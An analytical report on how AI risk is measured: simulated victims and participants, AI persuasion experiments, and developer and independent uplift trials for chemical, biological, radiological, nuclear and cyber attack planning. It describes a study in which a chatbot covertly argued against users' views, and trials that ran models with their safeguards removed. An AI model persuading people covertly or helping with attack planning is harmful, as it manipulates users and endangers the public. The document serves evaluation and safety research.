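Simulated victims would be less of a problem if language models responded as people do. Li and colleagues tested whether 12 language models, playing participants with similar demographics, reproduced 30 findings from 15 published studies of people on security and privacy. The findings covered attitudes, behaviour, and relationships, such as whether older people take security more seriously. The models' average scores ranged from 50 to 64 out of 100.

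The behaviour scores compare how often simulated people did something under two conditions. None of the scores is a percentage of correct answers. A behaviour score of 50 means the condition made no difference, and a lower score means the effect ran the wrong way. If 70% of simulated people disclosed something on a casual website and 50% did so on a formal one, the score would be about 54, even if real people behaved exactly the same way. To score 95, the first rate would have to be about 63 times the second. The published formula does not include the size of the effect among real people, so a high behaviour score means the simulated effect was large and in the right direction, but not that its size was accurate.

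In one test, simulated users decided whether to give a website false information. In the original study, people disclosed more when the site linked to a privacy policy. When the researchers described each persona's general attitude to privacy, 99 or 100 out of 100 gave false information whether or not there was a link. When they wrote the descriptions with the experiment in mind, all 100 gave false information without the link and only 21 with it. A tester who didn't know the human result could not have known which description to trust.

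More capable models were not reliably better at this. GPT-4.1 scored 50, while the smaller GPT-4.1-Mini scored 61, and GPT-5's score fell slightly when it had more time to reason. Li and colleagues suggest that stronger models may be worse at imitating the shortcuts people take when security isn't their main concern. The strongest current models are much more capable than any of the 12, but these results give little reason to assume they simulate victims better.

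A deception also has to change what someone believes. In *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*, Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026) asked 391 people in Britain for their views on three topics, including universal basic income. The participants read three Reddit comments on each topic and gave their views again. Six language models then simulated each participant, using that person's demographics, personality traits and first answer.

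When given people's real first answers, five of the six models showed no overall bias towards either side. Their errors for individuals were still considerable, averaging between 0.64 and 0.82 of a step on a five-step scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". People often kept their original view, while the models changed theirs more often but by less. The models' rankings of which comments a person would find convincing had almost no correlation with the human rankings.

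When the models had to predict people's first answers from their demographics and personalities, all six failed, and their predictions of the final answers became unreliable too. This matters for simulated victims because testers usually specify a persona's age and occupation without measuring how suspicious such a person is to begin with. The simulated people's tendency to shift often but slightly could also produce too many victims in a fraud test if a small change of mind were enough to get a reply, and too few if the victim had to be completely won over.

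### What counts as validation

Evidence that a model matched people in one study does not show that it will match them in the next. Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026) describe such evidence as heuristic in *This human study did not involve human subjects*. They consider it useful for exploratory research, which looks for ideas worth testing, but insufficient for confirmatory research, which tests whether an effect is real.

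Cui and colleagues compared language models with human participants across 156 psychology and management experiments. The models reproduced up to 81% of the main effects found in the human studies, but they also produced significant effects in up to 83% of cases where the human studies had found none. Suppose a single model had both rates and the human results were correct. The likelihood ratio for a positive result, which is how much more probable that result is when an effect exists than when it doesn't, would be 0.81/0.83, or about 1. A positive result from that model would therefore provide almost no evidence about whether the effect exists.

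That is a worst case, because the percentages are maximums and some of the human studies may have missed real effects. Cui's team and another group also found moderate to high correlations, roughly 0.5 and 0.85, between simulated and human effect sizes, but the models overestimated the human effects. The models could be fairly good at identifying which of two messages is more persuasive and still be wrong about how persuasive either one is.

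Hullman and colleagues prefer statistical calibration, which uses measurements on some real people to correct the simulated results. Suppose that 30% of 10,000 simulated employees click on a phishing link. The company tests 200 real employees, and 12% click, while the simulated versions of those same 200 click 28% of the time. The simulation is 16 percentage points too high for those 200, so the corrected estimate for the whole workforce is 30 − 16 = 14%. The correction works only if the 200 are representative, and the company still has to test real people.

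### Persuasion measured on people

Real participants don't guarantee a realistic result either. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. For eight weeks, one group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. A second group used an ordinary chatbot, and a third did the same and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

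The covert chatbot shifted opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point on a two-option policy question, and the single open conversation shifted it by 21. On the researchers' attitude scale, the shifts were 0.034 and 0.36 standard deviations, about an elevenfold difference. The setting can therefore change the effect of AI persuasion by a factor of ten or twenty. Exposure may explain part of this difference, because the covert chatbot could argue only when a user raised the topic, while everyone in the other group was assigned a conversation about it.

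Most tests with simulated victims resemble the open conversation. The model playing the victim is set up to read every message and keep replying, which builds in the assumption that everyone engages. If a conversation moves opinion by 21 points among those who take part, but only 1 person in 20 would take part outside an experiment, the average shift across everyone is about 1 point.

Once people do engage, AI can influence them strongly, including over money. In an online experiment reported in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Herweg, 2026), participants chose between two virtual index funds, one plainly better. A chatbot promoting the better fund increased good choices by over 20 percentage points, and one promoting the worse fund reduced them by almost 30. Human advisers with a financial incentive to persuade were less effective. The UK AI Security Institute's *AI out-persuades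 expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) compared leading models with champion debaters and professional canvassers. According to *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026), the models moved people's views about 5 points more across nearly 20,000 conversations and persuaded them to give more real money to charity.

Tadepalli argues that there is no evidence of comparable persuasion outside studies, even though every political campaign has access to the technology. Covert campaigns would be hard to spot, so this is only moderate evidence that the effects are small. It is also weaker evidence about fraud than about elections, because a campaign needs to sway a large share of voters, whereas a criminal who contacts 100,000 people can profit from just a few of them.

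### When a simulated figure is good enough

Simulated parameters are defensible when a wrong number would do little harm or when a later test would catch it. A security team can use them to explore what an attack might look like, or to decide which steps deserve an experiment with people. *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task* (Gröner and Chiou, 2026) used simulation this way. Its simulated users stopped benefiting from a personalised writing assistant after the first few summaries, so the researchers gave human participants 10 summaries instead of 20. The researchers learned only by running the human study that the results for the 30 people in the final sample differed from the simulated ones.

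Ranking the steps of an attack is also reasonable if the order holds when the assumptions change. An analyst can halve and double each uncertain value and check whether the same step still ranks first. In Murray and colleagues' models, AI appeared to help most with getting into a network, running malicious code and causing the final damage. But the pattern varied between scenarios, and in some the estimated chance of getting in fell with AI. A defender could use such a ranking to decide what to test first, but should be more cautious about using it to cut spending on the lowest-ranked steps.

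Headline rates such as "AI deceives 60% of victims" and "AI makes attackers ten times more successful" are claims about how people behave, and the only information in them is the size of the number. If a language model supplied the victims or the success rates, the publisher needs measurements on people from a similar setting to show that the number is about right. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* proposes checking published forecasts against recorded losses and reviewing the model if, for example, it predicts a tenfold rise in damage and losses don't change. That check can take years, and by then buyers and regulators may already have acted on the figure.

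## AI developers' human trials of their own models

Some developers test their own models on real people instead of assuming how people would behave. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, which Amazon published in July 2026, describes one of the largest of these trials. Anthropic's best-known trial had only 8 to 10 people in each group, but the company used the result when deciding how strictly to safeguard a new model. In both trials, participants wrote attack plans, which experts graded.

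### How Amazon ran its trial

Amazon researchers and specialists at the firm Nemesys Insights tested whether an unreleased model would help non-experts plan a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack better than internet search alone. They invited more than 7,000 people, of whom over 2,000 registered and 527 took part. The paper also calls the participants "red teams", a term for people who play the attacker in a security test.

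In three of the four domains, participants needed at least one college-level course in a relevant subject but could not have completed a degree in it. The nuclear domain had no minimum. The researchers reasoned that people with no training could not act on a model's guidance, and that experts could already plan an attack without it. The results are therefore little evidence of how much the model would help an expert.

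The trial had three groups:

- The control group wrote plans in a single six-hour session, using internet search.
- The second group did the same with the AI model from the start.
- The third group wrote plans without AI on the first day, then returned for four hours on the second day to revise them with AI.

The researchers calculated "generative" uplift by comparing the plans people wrote with AI from the start against all the plans people wrote without it on the first day. They calculated "revisionist" uplift by comparing the third group's revised plans with the same people's first drafts.

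The revisionist comparison has no proper baseline, because nobody revised a plan without AI. Four more hours and a fresh look would probably improve most plans, and the design cannot separate that improvement from the AI's contribution.

The grading was more careful. At least two technical experts and two experts in terrorism, crime or security scored each plan, and another expert joined when their scores were far apart. The graders were not told which plans had involved AI, and staff removed phrases that would have revealed it. Some graders may still have recognised AI-influenced writing, and the paper reports no check for this.

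The researchers call the study a randomised trial in an appendix, but they don't mention random assignment in the main text. There they say only that they tried to give each group similar proportions of people at each level of experience with language models. They may have randomised people within each level, which is a standard method, or sorted them by hand. Groups balanced on experience could still differ in motivation or scientific ability. Until Amazon explains the procedure, "controlled trial" is a safer description.

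Some of the paper's counts are also inconsistent. The group sizes add up to 531, four more than the stated 527, and the paper does not explain the difference. It lists 46 technical and 32 operational experts, or 78 in all, but elsewhere gives the total as 67. This is probably because the radiological and nuclear panels, with 11 experts each, had largely the same members. Counting the two panels as one group of 11 gives 67. Neither discrepancy is large enough to affect the findings.

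### What Amazon counted as material uplift

Amazon set two conditions for calling an uplift material. The difference had to be statistically significant at the 5% level after a Bonferroni correction, which makes the test stricter when researchers check many measures, since one might otherwise pass by luck. It also had to equal at least 10% of the measure's scale, such as 10 percentage points on a 0–100% scale. A measure had to meet both conditions for generative uplift and again for revisionist uplift.

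| Domain | No AI | AI from the start | AI on day two | Rated expert-level | Material uplift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | 47 | 45 | 45 | 69% | No |
| Biological | 45 | 49 | 45 | 19% | No |
| Radiological | 42 | 35 | 43 | 68% | Yes |
| Nuclear | 44 | 46 | 45 | 26% | No |

It is unclear whether the radiological result met the full rule. The paper's discussion of the result mentions only generative uplift on technical measures, and its recommendations also mention only generative uplift. The paper does not name any measure on which the revised plans also passed. Either there was such a measure and the paper omits it, or Amazon applied the rule more loosely than it was written. A looser reading would at least have been cautious, since it led Amazon to treat the model as riskier.

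Requiring both kinds of uplift could hide a real danger. In the chemical domain, participants who revised their plans with AI improved on operational measures, though there was no technical uplift. An attacker who already has a draft only needs help revising it, so a model could be useful to them and still pass Amazon's test. In at least one domain, the two comparisons showed significant changes in opposite directions.

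The 10% condition can miss large relative increases in small probabilities. Technical experts gave the AI-assisted biological plans an average 2.6% chance of causing mass casualties. Even if the plans without AI had scored zero, the increase would have been less than 3 percentage points, too small to count as material uplift on this measure. Yet a rise from 0.5% to 2.6% would make mass casualties about five times as likely. The biological plans could still have shown material uplift on other measures, such as accuracy.

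The experts also disagreed widely about these probabilities. Operational experts gave the same biological plans an average 19.6% chance of causing mass casualties, more than seven times the technical experts' figure. The trial assessed written plans that nobody carried out, so these figures are expert guesses, and the study cannot show which panel was closer.

Amazon's model passed a separate test of expert-level instruction in all four domains. To pass, graders had to rate at least 10% of the AI-assisted material as equivalent to expert level or better. They did not apply this test to plans written without AI, so the result does not measure uplift. A model may explain a subject as well as a specialist teacher without improving the user's plan, perhaps because the user could have found the same information online or cannot put it to use.

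Another test compared the experts' estimates of success with the record of real plots. In the database Amazon used, attackers went on to use a weapon in 3 of 42 radiological plots, so Amazon set the threshold for delivering a weapon at 7%. The AI-assisted radiological plans averaged 23%, which is above that threshold but well below the 55% threshold for chemical plots, also set at the historical rate. Using historical rates makes it easiest to flag a model in domains where real attackers have usually failed.

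### The retest

After the trial, Amazon added training data aimed at the weaknesses it had found and updated the model's content moderation system. It reports that the modified model no longer exceeded the thresholds in follow-up testing with the same framework, but gives no scores or participant numbers for that testing.

A model is more likely to pass a test of this kind when fewer people take part. Suppose, with invented figures, that a study uses 20 measures and that individual scores have a standard deviation of 20 points. With 45 people using AI and 90 working without it, a difference would have to be about 11 points to be statistically significant. With 10 people in each group, it would have to be about 30. A model that still gave people a 20-point advantage would usually fail the larger test and pass the smaller one. The follow-up is evidence that Amazon acted on its findings, but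 readers cannot judge how much of the uplift the company removed.

### Anthropic's acquisition trial

In 2025, Anthropic described a smaller trial in the system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, the document it published with the models to report their abilities, risks and test results. Participants from two outside contractors had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group used basic internet resources, while the other groups also had a version of Claude without its safeguards. Deloitte, a consultancy, graded the plans.

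| Group | Average score | Gain over control | Reported ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 25% ± 13% | | |
| With Claude Sonnet 4 | 42% ± 11% | 17 points | 1.70 |
| With Claude Opus 4 | 63% ± 13% | 38 points | 2.53 |

The 2.53 is a ratio of marks for written plans, so it does not mean that people with Opus 4 were 2.53 times as likely to obtain a weapon. Every participant's plan contained critical failures, so nobody produced a workable plan, with or without AI.

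The ratio is also imprecise. The card does not define the ± figures. If they are standard deviations of individual scores, the most favourable interpretation, the true ratio for Opus 4 could plausibly be from about 1.7 to 3.7. If they are standard errors, the range is much wider. The card also does not state whether the company assigned people at random or whether Deloitte knew which plans had involved Claude.

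Anthropic had decided that a ratio of 2.8 or less would keep risk acceptable and that 5 or more would create significant additional risk. But with a control score of 25%, even a perfect plan would give a ratio of only 4. The company gave an alternative upper threshold, a "raw uplift" of at least 0.8. If that means the difference between the scores, it was also impossible to reach, because the largest possible difference was 0.75.

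Opus 4's ratio was below 2.8, in the range Anthropic had called acceptable, but the company judged it too close to the limit to rule out a need for ASL-3, a stricter set of safeguards. Automated tests and red-teaming by outside experts also contributed to that decision. Anthropic could have cited its own threshold to avoid the extra safeguards, so the decision is some evidence that it used the trial honestly. It decided that Sonnet 4 did not need the stricter safeguards, although the trial had used an earlier version that was "likely less capable" than the released one.

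### Earlier trials, and what replaced them

Developers had run several trials before these. In 2024, OpenAI compared 50 biology experts and 50 students, some with GPT-4 and some with only the internet. On a 10-point accuracy scale, experts with GPT-4 scored 0.88 points higher than those without it, and students 0.25 points higher, but neither difference was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Both would also have fallen short of Amazon's 10% condition. That year, Anthropic tested Claude 3 with 30 experts and found no significant uplift. A later Anthropic laboratory trial found no evidence of uplift, but it had only eight participants. Amazon's paper dismisses the two 2024 studies in its main text for lacking control groups, but its appendix lists OpenAI's as a randomised trial and Anthropic's as a controlled one.

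These results are now mainly of historical interest because the models were far weaker than today's. Such trials were also uncommon. As of July 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) credited only one of seven developers, Anthropic, with a reported trial.

Anthropic asked whether Opus 4 helps people with basic training obtain a known type of weapon. It has since moved on from that question, and now treats its strongest models as though they can provide such help and applies safeguards accordingly. Its 2026 trials mostly recruited people with doctorates, and much of the testing concerned novel weapons, which would normally require rare expertise.

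In April 2026, Anthropic reported a trial of Claude Mythos Preview in which biologists had 16 hours to write a laboratory protocol for a known virus. Graders checked for 18 possible critical failures, any one of which would have ruined the procedure.

| Who wrote the protocol | Number | Average critical failures |
|---|---|---|
| People with Claude Opus 4.5 (earlier trial) | 10 | 5.6 |
| People with Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 | 6.6 |
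| People with Mythos Preview | 12 | 4.3 |
| Mythos Preview working alone | 5 runs | 4.0 |

The people with Mythos Preview did significantly better than a six-person internet-only group. But nobody wrote a complete protocol, and the average number of failures was well above 1.8, Anthropic's benchmark for notable performance. People with Opus 4.6 did worse than those with the older Opus 4.5, which may be due to chance or to the Opus 4.6 group having three days instead of four to complete their 16 hours. The model did about as well alone as it did with a biologist, so the trial may have measured the model's knowledge more than any change in what the biologists could do.

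Other recent tests had weaker baselines or none. In a second Mythos Preview trial, ten biologists planned catastrophic scenarios with AI, and graders judged how much it had helped, but there was no control group. In June, Anthropic described a trial of Claude Mythos 5 in which seven chemists had the model and three had only the internet. It reported "significant uplift" over the internet-only group, but one unusually weak chemist could greatly change a three-person average.

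Mythos 5 did best in an exercise with a beneficial goal, protecting a crop from an engineered disease. Each team paired a biologist with a specialist in using language models. Two of the three teams with a general biologist outperformed all three teams with a plant-disease specialist. The teams took 16 hours to do work that graders estimated would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI. Assuming eight-hour days, this implies AI made them about 36 times faster.

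The 72.5 days is a simulated human parameter, even though the trial had real participants, because nobody timed a team without AI. Later estimates show that such figures are barely comparable. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes graders' estimate that the work people submitted in a test of Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November, would have taken 15 working days without the model. By the same arithmetic, the newer model made people only 7.5 times faster. Mythos 5.2 is generally the more capable model, so the lower figure more likely reflects differences in the tasks and the graders' judgements than a less helpful model.

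Anthropic also asks participants whether they could have managed without AI. On the two Mythos 5.2 tasks, 13 of 16 and 14 of 16 people said it would have been impossible to finish in the 16 hours without it. Anthropic reports that in a September exercise with Mythos 5.1, seven of nine said it would have been impossible to complete the task at all. These answers show that people found the models very useful, but people who have just used a tool have little basis for judging how they would have done without it.

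### Choices that remain with the developer

A developer can run a careful trial and still influence what the public learns from it, for example through how it defines danger. In its April card, Anthropic acknowledged that its policy's threshold for novel weapons would apply to many models if read literally, because they already gave expert teams "significant help". The company said this reading did not match the risk it had in mind and it would probably revise the policy. By June, the threshold was whether a model could replace the scarce specialists needed to develop such a weapon. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists the new threshold among its policy changes.

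The new definition may be better, and Anthropic announced the change, but a threshold constrains a company less if the company rewrites it when its models reach the old wording. Mowshowitz agreed that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the new threshold, but asked what higher number would have counted as crossing it.

A trial can overstate or understate how much a released model would help an attacker, depending on the version tested. Anthropic usually removes the safeguards for human trials, which avoids refusals and shows what an attacker might do after bypassing the safeguards. The results may overstate how much help the public version would give. But trials take so long that participants often use an earlier version, which may be less capable than the one the company releases. For Mythos 5, Anthropic expected the tested and final versions to have similar abilities but did not compare them directly.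 Amazon did not name its model, so outsiders cannot match the results to a product.

When a trial has few graders, the choice of experts could decide its result. Of the three chemistry experts who assessed Mythos 5.1, two considered it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, while the third gave it 0 out of 4 for uplift. Changes to the scoring rubric can also make trials hard to compare. Anthropic partly addressed this in 2025 by reporting an earlier model's ratio under Deloitte's updated rubric (1.53 for Claude Sonnet 3.7).

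A developer decides whether to run a trial and how much to publish. Anthropic says it may skip uplift trials for models that do not advance the frontier, because the results are unlikely to change its assessment. This is a reasonable way to save effort, but the company has to know in advance which models those are. The September card for Mythos 5.1 describes no new comparison with an internet-only group. Reporting is also often incomplete. According to Amazon's paper, the researchers who created the STREAM reporting standard found no model report that met all its criteria.

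### The case for testing in-house

Developers have good reason to do much of this work themselves. Before release, others can test the model only if the developer gives them access, and a trial that begins after release is too late to prevent early misuse. Because Amazon tested its model first, it could modify the model before wider deployment. Some details are also dangerous to publish, since a full grading rubric for weapons plans could show an attacker which steps matter most and how to correct mistakes. Anthropic withholds some thresholds and results from the public for this reason but shares its complete assessment with outside testing partners.

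A developer can let outsiders test an unreleased model. The US National Nuclear Security Administration tests Anthropic's models for nuclear and radiological risks under a formal partnership, and gives the company only high-level results. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment, notes that Anthropic also let third parties test a version of Mythos 5.1 for other risks, such as those from autonomous behaviour. Anthropic disclosed no comparable outside check for chemical and biological risks. The reviewers agreed with Anthropic that the model probably fell below the novel-weapons threshold, but objected that the decision depended on the subjective judgements of perhaps fewer than ten experts.

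Developers can keep weapons information secret without keeping the whole trial secret. The reviewers suggest letting an outside assessor see all the non-public data and publish only conclusions about the risk. A developer could also safely publish how it assigned participants, how many were in each group and how the control group scored. Amazon published its group sizes and most of its grading method but not how it assigned people to groups, although doing so would have revealed nothing useful to an attacker.

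## Randomised trials by outside researchers

Outside researchers have run trials that are larger than most of the developers' own and easier to check. Two of their biology studies seem to contradict each other. In one, AI made no detectable difference to how many beginners completed a long laboratory procedure. In the other, it more than tripled beginners' accuracy on computer-based biology problems.

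### The Active Site laboratory trial

Active Site, a research non-profit, tested whether AI helps beginners with the laboratory work involved in building a virus from its genetic sequence. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial. The 153 participants were mostly undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. They worked alone in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for up to 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025. The researchers randomly assigned 76 participants to use only the internet and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models of the time from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

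Participants received a goal for each task, an equipped laboratory and safety training, but no protocols. They had to find a method themselves and choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones, and they could try as often as they liked. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a virus that does not cause disease. The main outcome was whether a participant succeeded at all three, because failing at any one would prevent a person from building a virus.

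The design avoids several weaknesses of the developers' trials. An independent statistician assigned the groups using a procedure that outsiders can audit, and the scientists who tested the samples did not know which group had produced them. The team also registered its main outcome before the trial began. It lowered the pass mark for virus production after the trial ended, but nobody analysing the results yet knew who had used AI, so the team could not have picked a mark to favour one group.

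| Task | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid (warm-up) | 78% | 82% |
| Growing cells (core) | 55% | 69% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 18% | 16% |
| Producing virus (core) | 12% | 18% |
| Measuring RNA (extension) | 7% | 10% |
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Only five people in the internet group and four in the AI group completed all the core tasks. The difference was not statistically significant (P = 0.759).

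The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of these differences was statistically significant either. Cell growing came closest (P = 0.059), and the AI group also succeeded at it about six days sooner. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, 80% of AI users and 62.5% of the others succeeded at cell growing (P = 0.025). This result is weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers tested several tasks without correcting for the number of tests, and leaving out people who dropped out can make randomised groups unequal.

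Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in one statistical model and estimated that AI multiplies the chance of success at a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. They also divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. These results are not independent, because they come from the same people, who had to pass the earlier steps of a task to reach the later ones. Still, the model gave a probability of between 81% and 96%, depending on the task, that AI helped people get further.

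The trial also illustrates why multiplying the average success rates for each step of an attack chain will underestimate how often the most capable attackers complete the whole chain. Participants had to succeed at growing cells before they could start producing virus, so anyone who both assembled the DNA and produced the virus had completed all the core tasks. If success at these two tasks had been unrelated, about 3% of the AI group and 2% of the internet group would have managed both. The real figures were higher, probably because the same capable people tended to succeed at every task.

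### What the null result excludes

As with Amazon's retest, a null result may only mean that too few people took part. Statistical power is the chance that a trial will detect an effect of a given size if the effect is real. Researchers usually aim for at least 80%. For two groups of *n* people each, with success rates *p₀* and *p₁* and an average rate *p̄*, the standard formula is

*n* = [1.96 × √(2*p̄*(1 − *p̄*)) + 0.84 × √(*p₀*(1 − *p₀*) + *p₁*(1 − *p₁*))]² / (*p₁* − *p₀*)²

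The 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided test at the 5% level, and the 0.84 to 80% power. With 77 people in each group and a baseline of 6.6%, *p₁* is about 22%. The trial therefore had an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if AI more than tripled the success rate, from about 5 people in 77 to about 17.

Hong and colleagues had expected the tasks to be much easier. They predicted that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group would finish, and a trial of this size would have had a 90% chance of detecting that difference. Given the internet group's actual success rate, they calculated that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a rise to about 12% and a 73% chance of detecting a rise to about 17%. A trial would need about 320 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6% to 13.2%.

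The result rules out somewhat more than the power calculation suggests, because the AI group did slightly worse. The 95% range for the difference runs from about 10 percentage points in favour of the internet group to about 7 points in favour of the AI group, or from 0.24 to 2.62 as a ratio. A rise from 6.6% to 22% is therefore very hard to reconcile with the data, while a doubling is only just within the range.

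The trial's result is about 2.6 times as probable if AI has no effect as it is if AI doubles the success rate, and about 7 times as probable as it is if AI triples it. These likelihood ratios use the unaided success rate that best fits each hypothesis. The trial is therefore weak evidence against a doubling and moderate evidence against a tripling. Even a doubling could add a lot of expected harm, so a government could not treat this result as proof that the models added no important risk.

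### What forecasters expected

The result surprised most of the people who tried to predict it. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues report a survey of 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virologists and 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), who gave their forecasts before the results were known.

| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
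|---|---|---|
| Virologists (median) | 30% | 40% |
| Superforecasters (median) | 8% | 16% |
| All 77 respondents (median) | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The trial is strong evidence against the overall median forecast, which implied a gain of 15 percentage points. It is much weaker evidence against the superforecasters' prediction of an 8-point gain, which is barely outside the plausible range, and the trial had only about a one-in-three chance of detecting an effect that small. The virologists erred most on the baseline, expecting nearly a third of beginners to succeed without AI. An expert who makes that mistake could misjudge the danger even if their estimate of uplift were exactly right.

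To see how the trial affected estimates of real risk, Parry and colleagues also asked respondents how likely it was that people would cause a disease outbreak in 2028, by accident or on purpose, that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion of damage. The median estimate was 0.3% before the results came out. Of the 65 respondents who answered again afterwards, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it, and the median fell to 0.2%.

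When the researchers asked respondents to imagine a later trial in which 25% succeeded with AI and 5% without it, the median estimate of the risk was 0.7%. A fivefold uplift in the laboratory therefore only about doubled their estimate. That seems reasonable, because the tasks cover only part of the attack chain and the forecast included accidents. But these estimates are judgements about an event nobody has observed at that rate, so they are better evidence of how experts reason than of the risk.

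After learning the results, respondents expected about 7% of AI users to succeed in a repeat with 2026 models, rising to 11% in 2030. A later review of the trial's records suggests these forecasts may be too low.

### Bad advice or clumsy hands

A common explanation for the result is tacit knowledge, practical skill that people learn by doing and find hard to put into words. Some of the trial's findings support this explanation. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, presumably because a video can show how to handle cells. Between weeks two and eight, AI users also became less confident that the models were useful, while people without AI became more convinced that it would have helped them.

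But the models also gave wrong answers. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) describes how researchers at RAND and SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, reviewed the AI group's conversations and laboratory notebooks. They focused on the DNA assembly task, which begins with choosing fragments, a step that a person can do entirely on a computer.

The original analysis counted 56 of the 60 people who requested materials as having chosen correctly, but many of them had requested several fragments, only some of which were right. The researchers checked what each person used in their last attempt and found that 27 had used the wrong fragments and another four the wrong method. That left 29 who could have succeeded at the bench, and 12 of them (41%) did.

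If better advice had put all 60 in that position and 41% had succeeded, about 25 people would have completed the task instead of 12. This estimate is optimistic because the people who chose correctly were probably more capable to begin with. It also doesn't measure uplift, since the reanalysis did not include a matching figure for the internet group. But it weakens the claim that beginners' lack of manual skill was the main obstacle. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes they found and cope better with poorly written questions, so a repeat of the trial could well find more uplift.

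### Answers at a computer

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found the large effect. SecureBio and Scale AI, a company that supplies training data to AI developers, led the collaboration. The 57 participants had little or no experience of complex biology experiments. They worked on problems from eight sets of biology tests, using either the internet alone or the internet and several leading models. Some problems were multiple-choice questions and others were long programming tasks, with up to 13 hours allowed for the longest.

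The headline figure, that AI made novices "4.16× more accurate", is an odds ratio. The odds of success are the chance of succeeding divided by the chance of failing, so they grow faster than the chance itself. Accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, an increase of about 12 percentage points, which made novices roughly 3.5 times as accurate. Later publications have repeated the looser wording, including Amazon's table of earlier trials and the review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026).

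Only the programming part of the study, with 47 participants, was a randomised trial. The other ten participants, from subjects such as English and philosophy, answered the written questions and alternated between working with and without AI. This design is reasonable because it compares each person with themselves, but the results for six of the eight test sets come from these ten people, most of whom were hourly paid staff. The result is good evidence that AI helped the participants, but weaker evidence of how much it would help novices in general.

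AI users did better on seven of the eight test sets. The exception was a virus-design problem, on which they scored 53% and the control group scored 58%. The researchers suggest that AI users lost their advantage in finding the key scientific paper because all participants were given it. This explanation is plausible, but the researchers had also accidentally left out part of the instructions, and some models had refused to help.

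Scale AI publicised the finding that AI-assisted novices outperformed trained experts on several tests. The experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question and no AI. The comparison therefore shows that AI can make up for a lack of training under those conditions, but not how much it would help an expert.

The paper also reports that 89.6% of AI users gave no indication of difficulty getting past the models' safeguards. Users who never met a refusal would also have given no such indication, so this is weaker evidence than a direct test of the safeguards. The figure may also count some people more than once, because it and the paper's similar percentages fit a total of 77 AI users, while the study had only 57 participants.

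### How both results can be right

Chance probably does not explain the gap between the two studies, because the ranges of their estimates barely overlap. The laboratory trial's model gave a ratio of 1.42 for a typical task, with a range of 0.74 to 2.62. Converting Zhang and colleagues' odds ratio in the same way, with a 5% baseline, gives a ratio of about 3.5, with a range of roughly 2.4 to 5.3.

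The most important difference is how the studies measured success. In the computer study, participants were scored on their answers, so a novice could succeed by copying a model's correct reply. The models working alone often scored higher than the novices using them, which suggests that much of the measured uplift came from the models' own knowledge. In the laboratory, a correct reply helped only if the participant recognised it as correct, carried it out and kept the cells alive for several days.

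The laboratory trial also required success at several tasks, while the computer study scored each answer separately. A model that is right most of the time helps with most questions but can still ruin a long procedure with one mistake. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* concludes from the two studies that uplift may be substantially greater for digital analysis than for physical laboratory work. This conclusion fits the evidence, but the studies differed in their participants, tasks and time limits, so comparing them can't show how much of the gap is due to the laboratory itself.

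An earlier pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US government research centre, favoured participants with AI, as did the modest gains on individual steps in the larger laboratory trial. According to *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, ten employees with no laboratory experience tried to make bacteria produce a harmless protein. On the first attempt, three of the five with ChatGPT finished, compared with one of the five without it. If ChatGPT had no effect, a difference at least that large in its favour would still occur about one time in four. After a second attempt, four people with ChatGPT and three without it had finished, and chemical tests confirmed the protein for three and two respectively.

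Experts also helped participants who got stuck, which may have hidden some of AI's effect. The pilot's researchers argue that trials like theirs should aim to explain how AI helps or misleads people rather than aim for statistical significance. While designing the study, they noticed that a version of ChatGPT with video and voice often told volunteers to press a red button on equipment that had none. Such an observation can explain a failure, but a larger trial is needed to show how often these failures matter.

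### RAND's hacking trial

Hacking should be a better test of AI's effect on a whole attack, because all the work takes place on a computer. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes such a trial, which the UK AI Security Institute commissioned RAND to run. Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 people with different levels of skill attempted three attack chains on practice targets. Half had AI models, including OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, and half worked without AI.

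Almost nobody completed the harder chains, with or without AI. On the easiest chain, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among participants with a technical background. The researchers say their estimates of uplift for whole chains were generally not statistically significant.

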